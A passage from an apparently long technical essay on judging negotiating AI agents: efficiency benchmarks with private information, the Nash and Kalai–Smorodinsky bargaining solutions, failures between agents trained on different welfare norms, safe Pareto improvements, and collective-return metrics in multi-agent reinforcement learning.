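*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a benchmark that allows for private information. A seller who produces an item for 30 negotiates with a buyer who resells it for 60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The seller considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

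The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs and players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule wherever possible. Liang and Xu took it from an existing supply-chain model and derived their own version for negotiations that the buyer opens. In this equilibrium, if the buyer moves first, the two sides reach a deal in round 1. If the seller moves first, the high-demand buyer accepts its offer, while the low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round 2.

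The study covers 9,840 negotiations between language models. In the main block, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves 240 times. The researchers varied the type of buyer, who moved first, and the discount factors (the fraction of its value a payoff keeps after each round). Both agents knew these factors.

| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
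| Agreement rate | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of maximum surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of maximum surplus, after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Private information explains little of this shortfall. Only one side has private information, and that side has two possible types, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply and the benchmark realizes all of the surplus before discounting. After discounting, the benchmark loses 3.6% of the surplus and the models lose 33.8%. A benchmark that allows for private information can therefore be nearly as demanding as full efficiency.

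The process also suggests that much of the delay wasn't useful signalling. Buyers who moved first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their opening offers revealed their types, as the theory predicts. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the average demand, which fits neither type. In some pairings, delay also helped one side get more. GPT-5.2, selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did in the opposite pairing, and earned $931 instead of $680.

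The loss from delay depends on the discount factors the researchers chose. These ranged from 0.9 to 0.4, and at 0.4 one extra round removes 60% of a player's payoff. The loss after discounting ranged from 25.3% when both factors were 0.9 to 38.8% in the worst setting, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 21–34%. Discounting also changes the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds. When they removed discounting from the prompts and payoffs, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no significant change in efficiency. An evaluator should choose discount factors that reflect how much the people the agents represent actually lose from delay.

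The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the benchmark, which the efficiency figures don't show. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer's benchmark share was about 13%, but the models' buyers got 40%. With the factors reversed, the benchmark share was about 91%, but the models' buyers got 71%.

### What still counts against an agent

Once the benchmark allows for private information, a developer can attribute almost any failed deal to something the agent didn't know. An evaluator can test this explanation by running the same scenarios with both players' values public. If the agents miss as many gains as before, private information isn't the reason. The size of the missed gains in the private version also matters. In the uniform case, even the best mechanism misses trades where the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by less than 1/4,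 but a pair that regularly fails to trade at a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2 is doing worse than its private information requires.

Refusing verifiable disclosure also counts against a player. The theorem depends on the players being able to lie. If a trusted mediator can check *v* and *c*, it can order a trade at the midpoint whenever *v* > *c* and achieve the full expected gain of 1/6. A buyer with a value of 0.6 then expects 0.09, compared with 0.061 in the double auction, so refusing lowers its own expected gain. A buyer with a value above about 0.85 expects less from the mediator than from the auction and has a selfish reason to refuse. That refusal is understandable, but private information no longer excuses the missed trade, because the buyer chose to keep it private. A refusal is easier to defend if disclosure would cause harm beyond the deal. Fearon's example is a state that would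 become vulnerable to attack by revealing its military capabilities.

An agent fails most clearly when it rejects an offer that, given everything it knows, is better for both sides. If a buyer who values a good at 0.6 refuses a final price of 0.5, with no later rounds or future dealings, the refusal can't improve the terms or send a useful signal. What the agent knows includes what the offer itself reveals. A seller's eagerness to sell a used car cheaply may suggest that the car is faulty, and Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which players may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient given their incentives. But if it is common knowledge that another rule is better for every type of both players and gives them no reason to lie, private information doesn't justify refusing it. Holmstrom and Myerson also show that it is enough to look for improvements within events that are common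 knowledge, a result that *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends.

Two other kinds of conduct are harder to excuse than an ordinary failed bargain. The first is refusing a fair protocol before learning one's type, because the agent doesn't yet have a weak position to protect. The second is delaying for just as long as the agent would have whatever its type, because such a delay reveals nothing about that type.

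## Choosing among efficient outcomes

Suppose the players in the negotiation know each other's utilities and can settle on any outcome on the Pareto frontier. Player 1 wants an outcome as close as possible to A, worth (10, 2), and Player 2 wants one as close as possible to C, worth (0, 6). The Pareto criterion does not rank any outcome on the frontier above another, so an evaluator who wants a single benchmark, or a developer who wants to give an agent a definite target, needs a further rule. Economists and mathematicians have proposed several such rules, called bargaining solutions. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which includes a primer on them, describes them as normative because they specify how the parties should share a surplus.

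### Four rules and what they choose

Let *g*ᵢ(*x*) = *u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ be player *i*'s gain over the disagreement point. The four best-known rules choose among efficient outcomes as follows:

- Utilitarian: maximize the total gain, *g*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*).
- Egalitarian: maximize the smaller of the two gains, min{*g*₁(*x*), *g*₂(*x*)}.
- Nash: maximize the product, *g*₁(*x*) · *g*₂(*x*).
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: choose *x* so that *g*₁(*x*)/*m*₁ = *g*₂(*x*)/*m*₂, where *m*ᵢ is the most player *i* could gain without leaving the other player worse off than no deal.

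The first two rules come from moral theories. Someone with an equal chance of being either player would expect to do best under the utilitarian rule. The egalitarian rule gives priority to whoever gains least. At the Nash solution, a small move along the frontier that raises one player's gain by 1% lowers the other's by about 1%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies a similar idea to training incentives. When two agents have different roles, it scales each agent's reward to that agent's own range before comparing them, because comparing raw rewards can penalize an agent that is cooperating fully.

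In the negotiation, both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes lie between B and A, where Player 2 loses 0.75 units for each unit Player 1 gains, so *u*₂ = 9.5 − 0.75*u*₁. The Nash outcome maximizes the product *u*₁*u*₂, which peaks at *u*₁ = 9.5/1.5, or 6.33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome gives each player 70.4% of their largest possible gain, which is 10 for Player 1 and 6 for Player 2. The egalitarian outcome lies between C and B, where both players gain 5.14.

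| Rule | Outcome | Lottery that achieves it | Outcome after tripling Player 2's utilities, in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (10, 2) | A for certain | (6, 5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.04, 4.22) | 26% A, 74% B | (7.04, 4.22) |
| Nash | (6.33, 4.75) | 8% A, 92% B | (6.33, 4.75) |
| Egalitarian | (5.14, 5.14) | 86% B, 14% C | (8.77, 2.92) |

Tripling Player 2's utilities leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes unchanged. The utilitarian choice moves from A to B, in Player 2's favour, because Player 2's gains now count for more in the total. The egalitarian choice moves in Player 1's favour, because Player 2 now seems to be doing well. A player who could choose its own scale would therefore want to scale its utilities up under the utilitarian rule and down under the egalitarian rule.

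How much the rules disagree also depends on whether the players can use lotteries or pay each other. If they can't use lotteries, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose B. If the payoffs are in dollars and the players can pay each other without limit, the frontier is the line on which payoffs total 12, and these three rules all choose (6, 6). The utilitarian rule then ranks all divisions of the $12 equally.

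### Why Nash's axioms force the product

The mathematician John Nash derived his solution in 1950 from four requirements, for problems where lotteries are available:

1. Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome is efficient.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the players leaves the set of possible payoffs unchanged, both players gain the same.
3. Invariance: changing the unit or zero point of a player's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
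4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The negotiation shows why only maximizing the product satisfies all four. Invariance lets us divide Player 1's utilities by 6.33 and Player 2's by 4.75, so that the outcome with the highest product becomes (1, 1). In these units, A is worth (1.58, 0.42) and B is worth (0.95, 1.05). Both pairs add up to 2, and every other agreement adds up to less.

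This holds beyond the example. Suppose some available outcome (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) had a total above 2, so that *a* + *b* was positive. The players could choose that outcome with a small probability *t* and (1, 1) otherwise, which would give them expected payoffs of (1 + *ta*, 1 + *tb*). The product of these payoffs would be 1 + *t*(*a* + *b*) + *t*²*ab*, which is greater than 1 when *t* is small enough. This contradicts the assumption that the maximum product is 1.

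This problem is contained in a larger one, where the players can have any non-negative payoffs that total at most 2. The larger problem is symmetric, so by the first two requirements its solution must be (1, 1). That outcome is also available in the smaller problem, so by the fourth requirement it is the solution there too. Converting back to the original units gives (6.33, 4.75).

### The dispute over the fourth axiom

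Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth requirement in 1975, because the Nash solution can give a player less when that player's opportunities improve. Suppose A becomes worth 4 to Player 2 instead of 2, and nothing else changes. The Nash solution moves to the improved A, worth (10, 4), so Player 2's gain falls from 4.75 to 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.04, 4.22) to (7.65, 4.59), so both players benefit.

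Their replacement is a monotonicity requirement. If Player 2 can get at least as much as before for every level of Player 1's gain, and Player 1's maximum gain hasn't changed, Player 2 must not end up worse off. The same applies with the players swapped. The utilitarian rule also fails this requirement. If B became worth (7, 6), Player 2's maximum gain would still be 6, but the utilitarian choice would switch from A to B, and Player 1's gain would drop from 10 to 7.

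The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't have the broader property that raising payoffs never makes anyone worse off, although *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) says in an appendix that it does. If we add an agreement worth (12, 0) to the negotiation, the most Player 1 could gain rises from 10 to 12, and the outcome moves to (7.6, 3.8), which leaves Player 2 worse off by 0.42. The egalitarian rule has the broader property as long as the players can reach an efficient outcome with exactly equal gains.

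The added agreement, (12, 0), also shows what the fourth axiom protects against. Nobody would choose it, and adding it does not change the Nash solution. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, a test designer can shift the benchmark towards either side by adding extreme deals to the options. This matters for synthetic scenarios, whose extremes are often arbitrary.

But options that nobody chooses can still affect whether a division is fair. Suppose a new regulation caps Player 1's gain at 6.33. The Nash solution stays at (6.33, 4.75), which gives Player 1 its maximum and Player 2 only 79% of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (5.39, 5.10), which gives each player 85% of its maximum. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a player's maximum should affect its share. For benchmarks, padding seems to me the more serious risk.

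### Alternating offers

The Nash solution also has a strategic justification that doesn't rely on anyone's sense of fairness. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing an outcome until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies both payoffs by a discount factor δ < 1.

Let *x* be the outcome that Player 1 always proposes in equilibrium and *y* the one that Player 2 always proposes. Each proposal gives the other player just enough to accept, which is δ times what that player would get by refusing and making its own proposal in the next round:

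*y*₁ = δ*x*₁ and *x*₂ = δ*y*₂.

Multiplying the first equation by *y*₂ and the second by *x*₁ shows that *x*₁*x*₂ = *y*₁*y*₂, so the two proposals have the same Nash product. As δ approaches 1, the proposals converge, and two efficient outcomes with equal products can only meet where the product is highest. In the negotiation with δ = 0.9, Player 1 proposes (6.67, 4.5) and Player 2 proposes B, worth (6, 5). Both products are 30. With δ = 0.99, Player 1 gets 6.37 if it opens and 6.30 if Player 2 does, both close to the 6.33 it gets at the Nash outcome.

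The more patient player does better. If Player 1's payoff shrinks half as fast as Player 2's and the rounds are very short, the equilibrium maximizes *g*₁² · *g*₂, and the outcome is (8.44, 3.17). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that in negotiation environments used for training, the discount factor determines the equilibrium, and the agent that moves first has an advantage that training cannot remove. An evaluator can cancel that advantage by having each agent move first in half of the games. A difference in patience is harder to justify, because the designer usually sets the discount factors, which determine the division.

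Rubinstein's model predicts what patient, self-interested players with full information would agree on, so the Nash solution is a reasonable forecast for such players. But although patience gives a player bargaining power, it doesn't morally entitle them to a larger share.

### Agents trained on different norms

Disagreement between the rules affects outcomes as well as measurement. If two developers train agents to aim at different efficient outcomes, the agents may reach neither. Stastny and colleagues appear to have been the first to demonstrate this with learning agents. They use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers train their agents on different welfare functions, which are formulas that rank outcomes by combining the players' utilities.

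In an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and (0, 0) otherwise. The utilitarian rule favours Bach, and the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both favour a shared coin toss between the two, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). In the symmetric version, every rule that treats the players alike recommends the coin toss.

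The researchers trained agents in repeated versions of this game and the prisoner's dilemma, and in two grid worlds where players collect coins. One grid world, the Coin Game, has a single cooperative outcome. In the other, a new variant, both players must step onto a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, but each can collect a "disagreement coin" of its own colour alone. Always collecting the cooperation coins maximizes the total reward but favours one player. A welfare function that also penalizes inequality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

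The experiments used two learning algorithms, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) and amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat). In LOLA, each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect its partner's learning, and nobody specifies a welfare function. An amTFT agent trains one policy to maximize a chosen welfare function together with its partner and a second policy to punish. It switches to the second policy when it detects a defection.

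To avoid favouring one norm in the evaluation, Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of policies π by its best result on any welfare function *w* in a set *W*:

max over *w* in *W* of [*w*(π) − *w*(πᵈ)] / [max over π′ of *w*(π′) − *w*(πᵈ)],

where πᵈ is play that corresponds to a failure of cooperation. If *W* contains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky both score 1, and failing to coordinate scores 0. The score still depends on *W*. Alternating between the concerts is efficient and maximizes the Nash product, but it scores only 0.9 unless the evaluator adds the Nash function to the set.

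In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they didn't. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, give the payoffs for the asymmetric concert game:

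| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequality-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA result is more worrying for developers because nobody gave these agents conflicting norms. Different runs of the same algorithm still settled on always Bach, always Stravinsky or alternation, and pairing agents from different runs halved the total payoff.

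The failure in the coin-collecting game depended on which player held which norm. A utilitarian agent in the first role and an inequality-averse agent in the second scored 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92. The disadvantaged player probably causes trouble only if it expects compensation. An inequality-averse player would take a disagreement coin as compensation, and its utilitarian partner would treat this as defection and punish it. A utilitarian player in the disadvantaged role would never try to take the coin.

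The experiments show that normative disagreement can destroy joint gains, but not how often it would. In the concert game, the researchers discarded utilitarian training runs that had learned the egalitarian outcome, which made the contrast between norms cleaner than training alone would have. They also assumed that agents know each other's rewards, so private information did not cause the failures.

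### Flexible agents and the partners who exploit them

The researchers' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of amTFT takes a set of welfare functions and starts with one. If the partner seems to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its functions. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the coin-collecting game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when only the inequality-averse agent was norm-adaptive and 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent was.

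The working draft shows the downside of flexibility with a simple protocol for the concert game. Each player announces a list of norms it accepts, and both follow a norm chosen at random from those on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, each player follows its own favourite norm and both get nothing.

| | Player 2: utilitarian only | Player 2: inequality-averse only | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
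| **Player 1: utilitarian only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1: inequality-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1: both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both norms, they average (3, 1.5). But Player 1 can then raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian norm, and Player 2 can raise its own to 2 by accepting only the other. If both do this, they get (0, 0). An agent that accepts both norms avoids this outcome when its partner insists on one, but it also rewards the partner for insisting.

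The example generalizes. Suppose Player 2 plays its part of an equilibrium based on its own norm. Player 1 can't do better than to play the matching part, by the definition of an equilibrium. Insisting on a different norm therefore helps Player 1 only if Player 2 yields. No level of flexibility removes this tradeoff between insisting and adapting, so a test of adaptability should include some partners who never adapt.

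### Evidence since 2021

These experiments don't seem to have been directly replicated, but several later works deal with the same problem. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a benchmark for language models based on the board game Diplomacy, and proves that a small version of its game has several efficient equilibria, with different players preferring different ones. Skilled negotiators should be able to settle on one of these equilibria, while less skilled ones may fail to reach any.

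*FAIRGAME* (2025) had language models play repeated Bach or Stravinsky. By the last rounds, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. Both models are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models which cooperate readily in the prisoner's dilemma do worse in Bach or Stravinsky, and that coordination improved when the prompt had the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Good results in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore weak evidence that an agent can settle a conflict between two efficient outcomes.

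These studies don't give the agents conflicting norms. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer. Its language-model agents follow opposed ethical frameworks and must allocate resources, but no allocation satisfies every framework. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) provides ready-made partners for Bach or Stravinsky. Some always choose Bach, some always choose Stravinsky, and others switch after every two rounds. An agent that does well with all of them can adapt to a partner's convention, although an exploitable agent would also accommodate the partners that never switch.

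### Gains that don't require agreement on a division

Players who can't agree on a division may still make their failures less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each principal tells its representative to play as well as it can. The principals could instead agree to restrict the representatives' strategies and have them value outcomes differently than the principals do. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the default would, however the representatives would have played.

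In Fearon's dispute over a territory worth 100, war is worth 40 to State A and either 40 or 10 to State B, depending on State B's war costs. State A demands 90, which State B accepts only if its costs are high. Suppose the states agree to replace any war with a coin toss for the territory, which is worth 50 to each of them. Both appear to gain, but State B would now reject the demand even if its war costs were high, because 50 is better than the 10 it would get by accepting. State A would then get 50, less than the 60 it could otherwise have had by making a modest demand, so it has reason to refuse the agreement.

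The states can solve this by instructing their representatives to treat the coin toss as if it were war. State B's representative then accepts or refuses exactly as it would have before. Each state now gets 50 instead of 40 after a refusal, and the payoffs from acceptance stay the same. State A's average payoff rises from 65 to 70. The states don't have to agree on who deserves the territory, and a State B with high war costs still gets only 10.

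The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the representatives play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) lists two common ones: players never use a strategy that is always worse than another, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each side must also be able to trust that the other gave the agreed instructions, so the paper studies promises that the other side can check by watching the game, such as a commitment not to use certain actions.

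Getting an artificial agent to follow such instructions is a separate practical problem. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to make a language-model agent respond to threats to burn money exactly as it would to threats to spend money on hurting its principal. If the agent does so, a threatener can threaten to burn money instead, which does not harm the principal when carried out. Methods based on scaffolding (software that controls how the agent uses the model) worked best, and fine-tuning also outperformed simple prompting.

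### What players can secure by renegotiating

Safe Pareto improvements leave part of the original problem unsolved, because there are usually several to choose from. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. For example, instead of tossing a coin, the two states could replace each war with a 60–40 division of the territory. Neither state would be worse off than it would be under war in that case also, but State A would keep all of the savings.

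*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the paper's example, two assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The payoffs are (3, 1) for the first time slot, (1, 3) for the second, (1, 1) for the third, and (0, 0) if the assistants choose different slots. If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their own principal's favourite slot and the meeting doesn't take place.

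Their programs renegotiate when that happens:

1. Each program checks that the other can renegotiate, and works out what their default strategies would produce.
2. If the result is inefficient, each announces a set of improvements it would accept. The set can depend on the other's program.
3. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in it dominates.
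4. Otherwise, both programs follow their defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have optimal programs that guarantee each player at least the worst payoff that player would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player, so the players can avoid (0, 0) without deciding whose favourite slot to use.

In the proof, a player adds outcomes to its set that raise its own payoff to this minimum. These outcomes give its partner at most what the partner would have had anyway or the partner's own minimum, whichever is higher. The partner therefore has no reason to withdraw offers in response, and the additions can help the player but can't hurt it. Adding outcomes more generous to the partner would be risky, because the partner might then hold out for them.

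The theorem assumes that players are certain the other program won't punish them for renegotiating or for extending their sets in this way. It also assumes that a player who is indifferent about adding outcomes will add them, that everyone knows all the payoffs, and that programs can read each other's code exactly. Current language-model agents from different developers don't meet the last condition.

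The size of the guarantee depends on the shape of the frontier. In the asymmetric concert game, it is (2, 1), compared with (0, 0) if the players fail to coordinate. In the five-agreement negotiation, Player 1's worst efficient payoff is 0, at C, and Player 2's is 2, at A, so the guarantee is only (0, 2). If the players' defaults lead to D, with payoffs (4, 4), the theorem does not guarantee any improvement, although B is better for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, since players with certain beliefs can fail to improve on it even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

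### Whether to score the division

Writing a bargaining solution into the criterion and scoring agents by how close they come to it would avoid much of this. C, where Player 1 gains nothing, would no longer get full marks, and agents trained for the benchmark would share a common target. The common target would be useful because agents with different norms did so badly together.

The drawback is that the score no longer measures joint gains alone. If the benchmark uses the Nash product, A scores 0.66 although it is efficient and has the highest total. An agent that helped its partner reach A would appear to have missed a third of the available gains. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that choosing between the Nash product and equal shares of the maximum is a choice of axiom rather than of optimizer. More capable agents won't settle that choice, and a low score may only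 mean that an agent's developer chose a different axiom.

AgenticPay (Liu et al.) partly separates efficiency from fairness. It reports that language models reach agreement easily but fail independently at efficiency and at splitting the surplus evenly. To identify deals that are both fair and efficient, it sets a threshold of 0.20 on the product of the two sides' shares of the maximum surplus. Among efficient deals, this accepts any split between about 28–72 and 72–28. But it also accepts an even split that wastes 10% of the surplus, so the threshold alone can't show which of the two problems a deal has.

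A weaker requirement rules out only divisions that no impartial rule would select. Stastny and colleagues compare outcomes worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). Swapping the players' payoffs in the second gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10), so any rule that treats the players alike and respects Pareto improvements must rank (15, 10) above (1, 11). In the negotiation, this test rejects C and every other efficient outcome that gives Player 1 less than 5.14. But the result depends on the units. If we triple Player 2's utilities, C passes and A fails. The test is therefore useful only when the players' payoffs share a unit, such as money or time.

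Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) simulated pairs of agents that travel to separate destinations and can save time by handling some delays together. Where several equilibria existed, the researchers applied all four bargaining solutions to the time each agent saved, and the agents' travel times were nearly identical. An evaluator can compute all four solutions before the test and, if they nearly coincide, use any of them as the benchmark.

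When they don't, the main score should not depend on how the gains are divided. The evaluator can report which of the four solutions the outcome is closest to, alongside the efficiency score and both players' gains. A bargaining solution belongs in the criterion when the parties themselves have adopted it, or when one principal owns all the agents and can decide how to weigh their interests. For an agent that will meet strangers, it is more informative to test whether it can reach an efficient outcome with partners who favour different defensible divisions, and to record what it gives up each time.

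## Rewarding the sum of returns or Pareto efficiency in training

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment and adjust their policies to get more reward. An agent's return is its total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the game. A developer who wants cooperative agents can reward them for the sum of everyone's returns, known as the collective return, or look for training methods that lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes.

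### What maximizing the sum guarantees

Any outcome that maximizes the sum of returns is Pareto efficient. If another available outcome gave every player at least as much and at least one player more, its sum would be higher. By the same argument, any outcome that maximizes a weighted sum is efficient if all the weights are positive.

A Pareto-efficient outcome need not maximize the sum of returns. In the negotiation, B, worth (6, 5), is efficient, but its total is 11, while A, worth (10, 2), has a total of 12. Training on the sum therefore favours moving from B to A, although Player 2 loses three units and the move is not a Pareto improvement. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that maximizing the sum can even violate individual rationality. If the negotiation also included an agreement worth (14, −1), that agreement would have the highest total, 13, but would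 leave Player 2 worse off than no deal.

Maximizing the sum of returns guarantees Pareto efficiency only at the true maximum, which training may not reach. For example, agents that move from D, with returns of (4, 4), to E, with returns of (8, 1), raise the sum from 8 to 9. But E is still Pareto inefficient, and Player 2's return has fallen by 3.

### Efficient outcomes that no weighted sum selects

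A developer can aim at other efficient outcomes by changing the weights. If Player 1's return counts *w* times as much as Player 2's, B has the highest weighted sum when *w* is between 1/6 and 3/4. Above that range A has the highest sum, and below it C does. At exactly 3/4, A, B and every lottery between them score 9.5, so the weighted sum gives agents no reason to settle on a particular one, such as the Nash outcome.

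Some efficient outcomes can't even tie for the highest score when the set of attainable payoffs is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and lotteries make the set of payoffs convex. Suppose lotteries are unavailable and B is worth only (6, 3). B is still efficient, because no other agreement is at least as good for both players. But no weight *w* lets B score at least as much as both A and C. The comparison with A requires 6*w* + 3 ≥ 10*w* + 2, so *w* can be at most 1/4, and the comparison with C requires 6*w* + 3 ≥ 6, so *w* must be at least 1/2.

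This is because a lottery between A and C would dominate B if the players could use it. For any positive weights, the lottery scores higher than B. The lottery's score is an average of A's and C's scores, so at least one of them must also score higher than B.

Learning agents can face this problem even with randomized policies, because each agent usually randomizes on its own. If the two self-driving cars each independently take the motorway with probability 0.8, both average 3.2, compared with 3 when both always take it. No other pair of independent policies is at least as good for both cars and better for one. Maximizing a weighted sum never leads to this arrangement, because giving one car the motorway to itself always scores higher. With equal weights, the total is 8 when one car has the motorway to itself and 6.4 when both randomize.

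Other formulas can reach these outcomes. Let *x* be any efficient outcome in which both players have positive payoffs, and choose *y* to maximize

min{*u*₁(*y*)/*u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*y*)/*u*₂(*x*)}.

The outcome *x* scores 1, and another outcome can match that score only if it gives both players at least as much as *x* does. When B is worth (6, 3) and is used as *x*, B scores 1, A and D score 2/3, and C scores 0. The drawback is that the developer must choose the target, or at least the ratio of the players' payoffs, before training.

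### Why the collective return became the usual measure

All the methods for mixed-motive games discussed in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) rely on the collective return as a measure, sometimes averaged per agent. It gives one number for comparing algorithms. It is also easy to optimize, because the sum of the agents' returns equals the return from their summed rewards. A standard learning algorithm can therefore use the total reward at each step to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change a policy to increase the return fastest.

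Unlike the sum of the players' returns, the product or minimum can't be calculated by adding up the product or minimum of their rewards at each step. If Player 1 earns 1 in the first step and Player 2 earns 1 in the second, the product of their returns is 1, but the product of their rewards is 0 in both steps. An algorithm that trains on the Nash product therefore has to track each player's return separately.

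The collective return also gives a clear answer in symmetric social dilemmas, where individual incentives conflict with the common good. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 when one player exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection, so the sum ranks mutual cooperation above exploitation. This is partly because Baumann's conditions for a social dilemma require mutual cooperation to give a player more than an equal chance of exploiting or being exploited would. If the total under exploitation were 5 instead of 3, the game would fail that condition and exploitation would have the highest total.

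Many training methods make agents weigh the group's interests alongside their own. In one common scheme that Du and colleagues describe, an agent's reward is (1 − β) times its own reward plus β times the group's average. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the average by 0.5, so the agent prefers to cooperate once β exceeds 2/3. In the negotiation, Player 2 prefers A to B once β exceeds 6/7. It then gives up 3 units so that Player 1 can gain 4, and the scheme doesn't compensate it for the loss.

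### When the social metrics disagree

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number can adequately track a system of agents with mixed incentives. They use four metrics:

- Efficiency is the total reward per time step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
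- Sustainability is the average time in the episode at which agents collect rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are active rather than temporarily out of the game after a hit from a rival's beam.

"Efficiency" here means the collective return and has nothing to do with the Pareto frontier. The negotiation shows how far the total, equality and Pareto efficiency can diverge:

| Agreement | Total | Equality | Pareto efficient? |
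|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 12 | 0.67 | yes |
| B (6, 5) | 11 | 0.95 | yes |
| C (0, 6) | 6 | 0.50 | yes |
| D (4, 4) | 8 | 1.00 | no |
| E (8, 1) | 9 | 0.61 | no |

D has perfect equality even though B is better for both players, so an agent rewarded only for equality would refuse to move from D to B. Sustainability has a similar weakness, because a group that collects a single apple in the last step gets the highest possible score.

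Perolat and colleagues trained agents in a commons game, where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in an area stripped bare. At first the agents moved at random, and the collective return was close to the highest it would reach. After about 900 training episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they destroyed the stock. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

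From about episode 1,500, the agents increasingly fired beams that removed a rival for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples could grow back. Efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, but peace steadily declined. An evaluator who saw only the collective return would find little difference between the harmless agents at the start of training and the later ones that had learned to stop one another from harvesting.

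In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others. Inequality rose on maps where agents could shut one another out. Exclusion may preserve a resource, but a higher total return doesn't show that the excluded agents are better off.

Researchers have not settled on better measures. Du and colleagues find little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness. Several later studies use sustainability and equality, but most of the other metrics Du and colleagues list apply only to one task or training mechanism.

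### Training agents to reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium

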